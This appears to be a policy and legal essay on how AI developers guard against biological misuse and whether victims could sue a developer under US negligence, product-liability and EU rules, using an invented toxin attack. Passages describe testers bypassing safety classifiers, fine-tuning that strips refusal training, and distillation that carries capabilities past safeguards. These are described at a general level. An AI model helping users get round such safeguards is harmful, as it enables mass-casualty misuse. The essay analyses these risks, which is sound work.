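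Classifiers seem to be much harder to get past than refusal training. Anthropic pays outside testers up to $45,000 for a new method that works across many dangerous questions, and more than 100 testers have taken part in a typical month. As of February 2026, it knew of no such method that had become public since May 2025, when it introduced stronger classifiers. Testers had found some privately. Most of these appeared to make the model's answers worse, but Anthropic took longer to block them than it had hoped. Such testing might help a developer show in court that it had taken reasonable care.

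Anthropic's confidence depends partly on its assumption that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a gap that closes quickly would be of limited use. It admits that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. Its own novice planning trial, which lasted two days at most, gives some reason to think that brief access could help a good deal with planning. Such access would probably help much less with months of laboratory work.

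### Reviewing and banning accounts

A single blocked request is poor grounds for banning anyone, as the false-alarm example shows. Investigators can learn more by looking at the whole account, including what else the person asked, where they work and how they reached the service. In the mosquito-borne virus case, one blocked grant application led Anthropic to a platform that was serving dozens of life scientists from regions where Claude is not available.

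In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and shared its findings with the authorities and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, so a strict developer may only be moving its most determined users elsewhere. A ban is probably more effective against someone acting alone, who has no organisation to replace the account, but that person can still use another chatbot or a library.

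The classifiers did limit the help in another of Anthropic's cases. They kept the company's stronger models from helping with the bird flu research, so the researcher had to use the weakest ones.

Account review also reduces users' privacy, because a developer can examine only the conversations it keeps. Some business customers use services that store nothing, and a hospital or drug company may have good reasons to need one. The platform used one of these services to hide its users' conversations. In February, Anthropic gave less priority to monitoring conversations after the fact, because it had not found the results useful enough. It now argues that developers need at least basic records to identify misuse in advanced biology. The later cases are a good reason to reverse the February decision.

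### Why verify the person?

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot make the most capable biology models safe to offer. Nobody can reliably tell what a user intends from a highly technical request, so "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm." Researchers developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating snake venom compounds that make blood pressure crash. A request to study those compounds could look the same whether the person wanted a medicine or a poison.

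Skilled attackers can exploit this ambiguity by describing their work as ordinary research. They may not need to lie. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even a perfect test of users' intent would not have flagged their requests.

Anthropic's classifier let through most of the work in the company's toxin and venom cases. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but these users were trained scientists working on new molecules that might become medicines. Blocking all similar work would have stopped a lot of useful drug research.

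Anthropic checks the user as well as the request. Under a trusted-user programme, a developer verifies a person's identity, institution and work, then relaxes the safeguards for them. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers and gave exemptions to a few hundred other people. It also offered an unrestricted government version to people with US security clearances and access to classified networks. Since November 2025, large organisations have had to obtain exemptions for the individual employees who need them, instead of for everyone.

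Access to the strongest models has grown slowly. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 discounted subscriptions in August, biologists and chemists still had to use its Opus models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in a programme, set up with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its Mythos models. Vetting takes time, and it probably favours people at large, well-known institutions over students, independent researchers and scientists in countries where the service is not available.

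The case for verification is strong for trained scientists, because their harmless and harmful requests can be identical. It is weaker for novices, who have no laboratory or training and so have few innocent reasons to want a complete production method. A classifier can block their requests for one without blocking many legitimate requests.

However, verification establishes who someone is, but not what they will do. If the Justice Department was right about the anthrax letters, they came from an army microbiologist who would have passed almost any check of his identity and employer. Someone could also steal a trusted user's credentials, which Anthropic considers unlikely but not implausible. Still, verified users can be traced, which should deter some people.

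### When anyone can download the model

Most of these protections disappear with open-weight models. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers, and there is no account for the developer to review or ban. Refusal training comes with the model, but O'Brien and colleagues report that further training can consistently remove existing protections of this kind, often within a few hundred steps. A developer that discovers a problem after release cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

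Data filtering is the main exception, because users can't switch off a lack of knowledge. Though imperfect, it is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. Open release allows outside research into how models work and makes power less concentrated in a few companies, so a safeguard that still works after release would be worth having.

Dangerous abilities can also pass from a closed model to an open one through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over when other companies distil Claude. In its own experiments, a distilled model could help people acquire dangerous capabilities, including in biology, even when the copied conversations contained little about the subject. Anthropic accuses several Chinese competitors of distilling Claude on a huge scale, and some of them, such as DeepSeek,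 publish open-weight models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping them, but its technical claim doesn't depend on who does the copying.

Safeguards on closed models can keep a new capability out of general reach only until open models catch up. O'Brien and colleagues put that lag at six to twelve months, based on 2024 estimates of general ability. No current figure for biology seems to be public. If the old estimate still held, open-weight models would have matched Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic could not rule out as a weapons risk in May 2025, by about May 2026. Beam's result in molecular biology also shows that an open model can now beat the expert score on that kind of written test.

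### Screening DNA orders

Some barriers work no matter which model a person has used. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for a dangerous sequence. This screening happens when someone tries to buy the DNA, so it could stop them even if an unmonitored chatbot had given them a good plan.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the research training provider CITI Program summarises in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Earlier federal rules relied mainly on suppliers' word that they screened orders. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will set standards and verify the organisations that do the screening. Approved suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), check who their customers are, report flagged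 orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

Once the requirements take effect, organisations with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from approved suppliers. This gives suppliers a strong commercial reason to comply, but CITI Program does not describe a duty on every supplier or private buyer. Screeners also face some of the same difficulties as chatbot developers, since a legitimate laboratory may need a dangerous sequence and a trusted employee may misuse one. Screening also doesn't affect weapons that require no made-to-order DNA. Its advantage is that a supplier can refuse to ship a physical product, whereas a developer can't take back an answer its chatbot has already given.

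## Could a victim win a negligence claim against a developer?

Suppose a man with a science degree spends several weeks asking a chatbot about a toxin. The developer's classifier blocks some of his requests and misses others. He makes the toxin, releases it at a public event and injures 200 people. Police find the conversations on his laptop. He goes to prison and has no money, so the victims sue the developer in an American court.

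Negligence is the obvious claim. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, since strict liability depends on unsettled questions such as whether a chatbot counts as a product. The victims would have to establish five things:

- **Duty of care:** the developer had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them.
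- **Breach:** it failed to take that care.
- **Cause in fact:** the attack would not have happened without that failure.
- **Proximate cause:** the failure and the harm are closely enough connected for liability to be fair.
- **Damage:** they suffered a kind of loss that negligence law compensates.

If they fail on any one of these, they lose.

No American court appears to have decided a case like this, but related ones are pending. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reports that the widow of a man killed at Florida State University is suing OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman. Another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, includes claims of negligent design and negligent failure to warn, according to Courthouse News. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be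 halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to halt that case in April. His ruling was about the overlap with a case in state court, so it is weak evidence of whether the negligence claims will succeed.

### Did the developer owe strangers a duty?

The victims never used the chatbot and have no contract with the developer, but that alone doesn't defeat their claim. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a general duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A driver owes pedestrians a duty on the same principle.

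The developer would reply that someone else committed the crime, and American courts usually hold that nobody has a duty to anticipate and prevent the crimes of others. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), a case about the Oklahoma City bombing, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma described two exceptions in that state. The first covers special relationships, such as landlord and tenant, so it would not help victims who were strangers to the developer. The second applies when a defendant's own act exposes people to a high and recognisable risk of crime that a reasonable person would have taken into account. The victims would have to argue that releasing this chatbot with these safeguards was such an act.

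Even then, a judge may refuse to recognise a duty for reasons of public policy. Ramakrishnan cites an example from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Courts have ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether a customer has a valid licence, even though some customers will foreseeably drive badly. A developer could argue that a general-purpose chatbot is as ordinary a product as a car, and that if it had to pay for every misuse, it would stop answering useful questions about medicines and chemicals.

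The victims have a good answer to the comparison with car dealers. A dealer loses control of a car after selling it, whereas the developer of a closed model runs the model itself, processes every request and can refuse the next one. The victims could also ask for a narrow duty to take reasonable care that the chatbot does not help people make weapons capable of mass injury. This duty should worry a judge less because it would not affect most uses of the chatbot. Ramakrishnan thinks that developers should sometimes be liable for misuse, but that courts may need to limit the duty and dismiss many such claims early.

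Judges decide whether the developer owed the victims a duty, and they can do so before the victims have seen any of the developer's internal documents. If they find no duty, the developer never has to explain which precautions it took.

### Was the developer careless?

If the case goes further, a jury would normally decide whether the developer took reasonable care. A well-known way to frame the question is the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947):

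careless if B < P × L

B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose the victims say that the developer should have trained its classifier to recognise more toxins. The figures here are invented. An attack like this one causes losses of $400 million, and the better classifier would have cut the chance of one from 1% a year to 0.5%:

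expected loss avoided = 0.5% × $400 million = $2 million a year

If the only cost of the better classifier is the $500,000 a year needed to run it, leaving it out was careless. But the classifier also blocks more students, doctors and toxicologists, and if those false alarms cost users another $3 million a year, the total burden is $3.5 million and the developer's decision was reasonable. Ramakrishnan sees this as an advantage of negligence over stricter forms of liability, because benefits to people other than the developer can count.

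The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If the classifier would have cut the risk by two percentage points instead of half a point, the expected saving would be $8 million and the developer would again count as careless. Righetti's estimate of the yearly risk of an AI-assisted epidemic was very uncertain, so expert witnesses could probably defend very different figures. Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. A judge would usually ask them instead what a reasonably careful company would have done.

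Much of the evidence would come from the developer's own documents. Suppose the developer promised in its safety framework to use classifiers on any model that could help people with basic technical training make a toxin weapon. It then reported in the system card that a model could do this, but launched the model before the classifier covered toxins. The framework would help the victims show that the precaution was feasible and that the developer thought it necessary, and the system card would show that the developer knew about the danger. The developer could answer that it had voluntarily promised more than reasonable care requires.

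If the developer had kept its promises, the same documents would help its defence. They might show that it tested the model, paid outsiders to attack the classifier and quickly fixed the gaps the outsiders found. That would be good evidence of care, but a company can't set its own legal standard by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

Some documents could help either side. For example, OpenAI reportedly lowered GPT-5's biology rating. Records showing that better tests justified the change would support the company's defence, while records showing that it mainly wanted fewer refusals would support a claim of carelessness.

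Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Several frontier developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, so a company that released an equally capable model without any would be in a weak position. Doing what competitors do helps a defendant, but a jury can still find that the whole industry was careless. Obeying the relevant regulations usually isn't a complete defence either.

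Ramakrishnan proposes making breach easier to prove when a model clearly malfunctions, by letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour without further evidence about how the company built it. This might help the victims if the man had announced that he wanted to poison a crowd and the chatbot had kept helping him. It would help them little if he had posed as a pharmacology student and asked questions a real student might ask.

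### Would the attack have happened anyway?

The evidence on uplift is central to proving cause in fact. The victims must show a probability above 50% that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. The usual defence, that the information was already public, is an argument about cause in fact. If the man would have found the same facts without the chatbot and used them just as well, the chatbot did not cause the attack.

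Uplift can be converted into a rough probability of causation. Suppose that U is the ratio of the success rate with a chatbot to the success rate without one, and that the chatbot never ruins an attack that would otherwise have worked. Then, among attackers who used a chatbot and succeeded:

share who would have failed without it = 1 − 1 ÷ U

If the uplift, U, is 2, the share is half. Any higher uplift makes causation more likely than not, if nothing else is known about the attacker. The best estimate from the Active Site trial was 1.42, which gives a share of about 30%, so on that figure alone the victims would lose. At the top of the trial's range, 2.62, the share is about 62%, and they would win.

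Neither side could base its case on those figures, because the trial used harmless biology tasks and models from mid-2025, while this attacker used a toxin and perhaps a much better model. Larger ratios from written tests, such as the 2.53 in Anthropic's novice planning trial, can't be used in the formula because they compare scores for plans rather than rates of successful attacks.

Evidence about the particular attacker would be more persuasive than any average. If his notes show that he failed for months, then succeeded a week after a chatbot diagnosed the problem, a jury could easily find that the chatbot made the difference. If he was an experienced chemist who asked it to tidy up a plan he had already written, the chatbot probably made no difference. The victims could also argue that he would never have tried without the chatbot's encouragement or apparent expertise. In that case, it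 could have caused the attack even if it did not improve his chance of success.

But uplift studies usually compare a chatbot with the internet, whereas a court has to ask what would have happened if the developer had taken proper care. If the developer had used a better classifier, the man might have turned to a competitor's chatbot or an open-weight model, as the platform in Anthropic's mosquito-borne virus case did when Claude refused. Any developer, careful or careless, could then argue that its care would have made no difference. It will be harder to blame any single company as the alternatives become more capable and permissive.

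State law may affect how a jury decides causation. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence claims in several pending chatbot cases to depend on causation, and notes that California's test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. This test usually gives the same answer as asking whether the harm would have happened without that conduct, but it is easier to apply when several causes combined. Trivial help would still not count as a substantial factor.

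All of this assumes that someone discovers the chatbot's role. In this example, police found the conversations. If they hadn't, the victims might never have known they had a claim.

### The fertiliser cases

Even if the chatbot made the attack possible, the developer could argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. The developer's best precedents are two cases about fertiliser bombs.

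In April 1995, a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Victims sued ICI Explosives, which they said had made the fertiliser in the bomb. They alleged that ICI had sold an explosive grade as ordinary fertiliser and left out additives that would have prevented detonation. They also alleged that ICI employees had attended a symposium in the early 1970s where a speaker raised the danger of malicious explosions. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma assumed these allegations were true and still dismissed the case.

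Under Oklahoma law, a later act breaks the chain of causation if it is independent of the defendant's conduct, sufficient by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. The court held that selling fertiliser does not lead naturally to a bombing, so the crime was independent. It accepted that the fertiliser may have made the bombing easier, but said that the bombers had directly caused the injuries. ICI may have known in general that terrorists could use fertiliser, but that did not make this attack reasonably foreseeable, especially as a farmers' cooperative in Kansas had sold the fertiliser. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1998.

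The other case arose from the February 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued three fertiliser companies. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), the Port Authority alleged that an inexpensive process for making one of the fertilisers non-detonable had existed since 1968 and had been free for anyone to use since 1985. Several European countries had restricted such fertilisers, and Peru had banned sales in 1992 because of terrorist bombings.

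On these allegations, the Hand formula would probably have favoured the Port Authority. The trial judge said at a hearing that he could not believe a jury would deny recovery. But he dismissed the case without a trial, and the appeals court agreed. It held that the companies had no duty to prevent a criminal use completely foreign to the product's purpose. The fertiliser was not explosive until the terrorists mixed it with other substances, and the companies had no control over it after the sale. The court also held that the terrorists' acts had broken the chain of causation.

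These decisions are a serious obstacle for victims suing the chatbot's developer. Like the fertiliser, a chatbot has a legitimate purpose, and its answer is arguably further from a weapon than the fertiliser, which physically became part of the bomb. The attacker still had to get materials, do the laboratory work and choose to poison people.

But a chatbot differs from fertiliser in ways that help the victims. The developer in this example kept control of the chatbot and could have cut the man off at any point during those weeks. The answers were already about how to make the toxin, so nobody had to alter them to make them dangerous. A court in California could also take a different view from the precedents, because federal courts decided both cases under the law of Oklahoma, New York and New Jersey.

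### Can a developer call its own warning unforeseeable?

Unlike fertiliser companies, AI developers publish something close to an estimate of how much their products would help an attacker, as Anthropic did in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. If the chatbot in this example came with a similar finding that it could help people make known weapons, its developer could hardly argue that it had not foreseen the danger.

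A developer would also have a more technical argument. Under the New Jersey law that the Third Circuit applied, the test is what the industry could reasonably have anticipated from its general experience, not what one company happened to foresee. The court found that the World Trade Center bombing had been no more than a "remote or theoretical possibility", given one accident 50 years earlier, one American attack almost 30 years earlier and scattered incidents abroad. A developer could point out that no biological attack has been publicly traced to a chatbot's help. It could also say that its published warning was a precaution about a risk it considered low, not a prediction.

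This argument is weaker for AI because the warnings come from the whole industry. Several competing developers test for the same misuse and have built safeguards against it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from experts and companies will tend to support a finding that serious misuse is foreseeable. They consider it plausible that many courts will let such claims go to a jury. After a first attack, developers would find it much harder to argue that a second was too remote to foresee.

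The victims could also use a rule from the Restatement that the Oklahoma City plaintiffs cited. If a company's conduct is careless because it risks a certain crime, that crime does not break the chain of causation. Without such a rule, a company that carelessly omitted a safeguard against poisoners could always escape liability by blaming the poisoner. The Oklahoma City plaintiffs failed because the judge thought the risk too slight for a reasonable company to guard against. A developer that had built a classifier to prevent such a crime would find it difficult to argue that the risk was too slight.

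Proving foreseeability might still not be enough. In one New York case that the Third Circuit discusses, someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules, as someone had done four years earlier. The court held that the manufacturer had no duty to design its product to frustrate criminal tampering. Judges have also protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable crimes, partly because they considered such liability undesirable. States differ on this, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect them to differ on AI as well.

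A developer that has warned of this misuse would therefore do better to argue that liability would be unfair or harmful to society than to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Courts have accepted the first argument even when the danger was obvious.

### What could the victims recover?

The 200 injured people would find damage the easiest element to prove, and could claim for medical costs, lost earnings and suffering. Negligence law compensates purely financial or emotional harm only in limited circumstances, so damage would be harder to prove for a restaurant that lost business when police closed the street, or a witness who was terrified but unhurt. Judges may also restrict liability when the total would be enormous or impossible to estimate.

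The developer would want the jury to put most of the blame on the attacker. Suppose the losses come to $400 million and the jury assigns him 90% of the responsibility. In some states, the developer would pay only its 10%, or $40 million. In others, the victims might be able to collect the full $400 million from the developer, because the attacker can't pay.

### When someone else altered or supplied the model

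The claim is very different if the chatbot ran on an open-weight model. Suppose a company published the model with refusal training, a stranger removed that training and posted the altered version, and the attacker ran it at home. The company could not have blocked his requests or closed his account. The victims would have to argue that publishing the model was careless, or that the company should have removed more of the dangerous knowledge from it first.

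New York law would give the company a strong defence. The Third Circuit cites a 1980 New York decision about a worker hurt by a machine after someone removed its safety guards. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for an injury caused by a later modification that substantially altered the product, "however foreseeable" that modification was. Removing a model's refusal training looks very similar to removing those guards.

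New Jersey is more open to such claims, because manufacturers there can be liable for alterations that the industry could reasonably have anticipated. AI developers could probably have anticipated the removal of refusal training, since it takes so little further training. But a claim in New Jersey would be uncertain too. In a case there about a heater whose safety valves a buyer had removed, the court ruled for the manufacturer on proximate cause without deciding whether the manufacturer had a duty.

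The company's responsibility should also depend on what the stranger changed. If the original model already knew how to make the toxin and the stranger only removed its safeguards, the victims could trace the danger back to the company. If the stranger taught the model how to make it, the company's responsibility is much weaker. The stranger would also owe a duty of care, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

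To show breach, the victims could argue that the company should have filtered its training data. Filtering was inexpensive enough in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment to count as a small burden under the Hand formula, if the method works on larger models. The company could emphasise the public benefits of open release. It would also have a good argument on causation if the attacker could have downloaded a similar model from someone else.

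Suppose instead that the attacker used a chemistry tutoring app, whose maker paid the developer for access to a closed model. Both companies could have prevented the harm. The developer still ran the model and could have kept its classifier on. The app's maker wrote the instructions for the tutor, knew who its customers were and perhaps saw their conversations. The victims would probably sue both, and a jury could divide the blame between them.

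The developer might argue that it was a component supplier. Under the rule the Third Circuit describes, such a supplier is generally not liable unless the component was defective or the supplier substantially participated in designing the finished product. That defence would be stronger if the app's maker had misled the developer about its users or switched off a safeguard without permission. It would be weaker if the developer had helped build the tutor, or had agreed to relax its classifier without checking who would use the app.

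Ramakrishnan gives a similar example in which a developer supplies a model to a university, which carelessly adapts it to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the university may be liable for a wrong diagnosis, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to suspect the university would be careless. Some people in the industry go further and say that only those who build specific applications should be liable, never those who make the underlying model. Ramakrishnan rejects this view. It also suits the tutoring app badly, because the developer may have been the only one able to recognise a dangerous request.

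The two companies can agree in their contract that one will reimburse the other for any damages. That decides which company ultimately pays, but it doesn't bind the victims, who never signed the contract.

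## Can a chatbot be a defective product?

The victims of the toxin attack would have an easier case if they did not have to prove that the developer was careless. In most American states, the maker of a defective product is strictly liable for injuries the defect causes, while a service provider is usually liable only for negligence. The victims could claim both strict liability and negligence in one lawsuit, but they would have to prove causation for either.

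Calling a chatbot a product helps victims less than the term "strict liability" suggests. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mix of standards that varies by state and includes some close to negligence. It is strictest when one item differs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. A chatbot that answers a hazardous question may be working much as its developer designed it, so victims would have to challenge the design or the warnings.

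### How courts have treated software

American product law developed around physical objects such as cars and water heaters. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that courts had rarely considered whether software was a product, and that the answer usually seemed to be no unless the software was part of a physical product.

Courts have been especially reluctant to treat ideas as products. In 2002, a federal court in Connecticut rejected a product claim over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab the claimant's son, because the harm came from the game's expressive content. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is closer to the toxin example. Two people fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product.

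More recent decisions have looked at how software works. In 2022, a Florida court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a case about a driver the app had allegedly distracted. In 2023, a California state court thought Facebook was more like a service, but a federal court in the same state allowed product liability claims over specific features of social media platforms. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a shift from viewing software as a service to viewing it as a product, which has now reached chatbots.

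### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading chatbot case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of talking to characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The app's maker argued that the app was a service and that product law did not cover ideas.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) go ahead. Her order separated complaints about what the characters said from complaints about the app's design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' humanlike mannerisms. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the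 app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. Conway did not decide whether the app was actually defective or had caused the death, and she was not prepared to rule that its output was protected speech. Commentators disagree about how much she decided even on whether the app is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) emphasises that she rejected the company's categorical argument about software, while *The Listener's First Amendment* interprets the order as treating the app as a product without holding that it is one. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms (Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, 2026), so no trial or appeal will clarify the point.

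No later ruling seems to have settled whether a chatbot is a product. In February 2026, a California judge coordinated at least nine lawsuits against OpenAI as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but that title is not a finding that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is not a product and chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

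A weapons case would be a harder test of Conway's distinction than *Garcia* was. The attacker in the toxin example used what the chatbot told him, so the developer could compare the chatbot's answers to the mushroom book. The victims would blame the classifier for missing his requests, or the developer for not reviewing his account after the classifier had blocked several others. Conway's reasoning helps the victims, since she thought the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But every answer results from how someone built the model, so without some limit, this reasoning would abolish the old rule about ideas. The victims would have a stronger case if they criticised the safeguards rather than the wording of the answers.

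### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Ayanian explains that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the California cases about a suicide, rely on this test. They also allege that the lack of effective content safeguards is a design defect, according to Anderson Kill.

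Most people would expect the chatbot to stop helping if the man announced that he wanted to poison a crowd. But they would have little idea how often a good classifier should catch him if he posed as a pharmacology student. California courts generally reserve the consumer expectations test for products that people can judge from everyday experience, which may exclude the second case. The developer might add that the chatbot did exactly what its customer, the attacker, expected, but that is a poor defence because the test is based on what an ordinary consumer would expect.

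The other main test weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. In many states, the victims would have to identify a feasible alternative that would have reduced the risk, and show that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once victims show that the design caused their injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The burden of proof could decide a chatbot case, because nobody knows the probability of an attack with any precision, so the side that has to prove how large the risk was will usually lose.

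### What would the safer alternative be?

The National Law Review points out that this test is difficult to apply because developers often can't trace an answer to any specific piece of programming. That makes it hard to say which part of the model should have been different. But the victims could propose a better classifier, which is separate from the model, so they would not need to explain why the model wrote what it did.

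If the alternative design would answer fewer questions, that counts against it. Suppose again that an attack would cost $400 million and that the existing design leaves a 1% chance of one each year. These figures, like the others, are invented.

| Proposed alternative | Yearly chance of an attack | Expected loss avoided | Running costs and lost useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block almost all biology questions | 0.4% | $2.4 million | $12 million |
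| Block detailed help with making toxins | 0.6% | $1.6 million | $0.9 million |

The broad classifier prevents more attacks but costs five times what it saves. The narrow one is worth its cost, so the victims should propose the narrowest change that would still have blocked this attacker's disguised questions.

Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 could help either side. The company rewrote its classifier, which shows that developers can make safeguards more precise, but also that the first version had serious drawbacks. A programme for vetted scientists would weaken a developer's argument that safeguards hold back research, since the people with the best reasons to ask could still get answers.

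### Warnings and bystanders

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger. Garcia's claim survived partly because she said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. A poisoner already knows that poison is dangerous, and the 200 victims would not have learned from a public warning which event to avoid. A failure-to-warn claim makes more sense if the attacker used the chemistry tutoring app described earlier. If the developer had told the app's maker that the model could help with toxins, the maker might have added its own safeguards.

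The victims' status as bystanders is a smaller obstacle. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), and every other state that had considered the question had already done the same. The widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting claims both strict liability and negligence. But a bystander who can bring a strict liability claim must still overcome the argument that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation.

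### Is building advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

A separate form of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and does not require a defective product. Van der Merwe and colleagues list the factors courts consider, including how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is.

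Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply this doctrine to training and deploying advanced AI. In a negligence case, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and juries seldom ask whether the company should have built the system at all. Weil worries that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still impose a serious risk on everyone else.

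Negligence and strict liability differ most clearly in who bears the risk that remains after reasonable care. If a careful developer still leaves a 0.5% yearly chance of a $400 million attack, the expected loss is $2 million a year. Victims bear that loss under negligence, whereas under strict liability the developer bears it and so has a reason to look for new precautions or delay a release.

Courts are generally reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Few companies train frontier models, which supports Weil's argument, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so the outcome depends largely on whether a court looks at the training or the use. Strict liability could also discourage useful releases because it would leave out benefits to other people, which courts can count under negligence, as Ramakrishnan notes.

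Misuse fits the doctrine especially badly. Under the most recent Restatement, an activity qualifies only if it remains highly dangerous when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and someone who uses a chatbot to poison people is not taking reasonable care. Weil's proposal is much more convincing for a system that causes harm by itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts usually refuse to apply this form of liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. This limit would protect the publisher of an open-weight model more than a company that runs its own.

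### The European Union's new rules

EU legislation has settled much of what American courts are still debating. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left the status of software unclear. However, a substantial update can bring an existing chatbot under the new rules.

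No court has yet had a chance to apply the directive's rules to a chatbot. The directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so a developer could argue that an answer about a toxin is information. The victims could reply that the fault lay in software that should have withheld the answer.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Any injured person can claim, including a bystander, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The directive's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children, which are very different from deliberate poisoning. But courts must consider all the circumstances, and the public may well be entitled to expect that a chatbot won't guide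 someone through a poisoning.

The rules on evidence would help the victims more clearly. If they present a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That might include records of the attacker's blocked requests and tests of the classifier. The court must presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
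- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in reasonably foreseeable use.

The last presumption probably would not apply to an attack, because the directive's preamble ties foreseeable use to lawful behaviour. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victims need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely, without explaining how the model works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

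The directive also bars courts from reducing a manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party's act, such as an attacker's crime, helped cause the damage along with the defect. A developer that would pay only a 10% share in some American states could therefore owe victims all of their compensable losses in the EU. The victims would still have to establish the defect and the causal link, by proof or by presumption, and the developer could argue that the crime was the only real cause.

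A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer whose own system card had described the danger would find it hard to use. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption might protect a university that publishes an open-weight model, but it would not protect a company that charges for one. Anyone who substantially alters a model outside the original developer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer.

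The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who cannot show a defect must therefore rely on each member state's negligence law.

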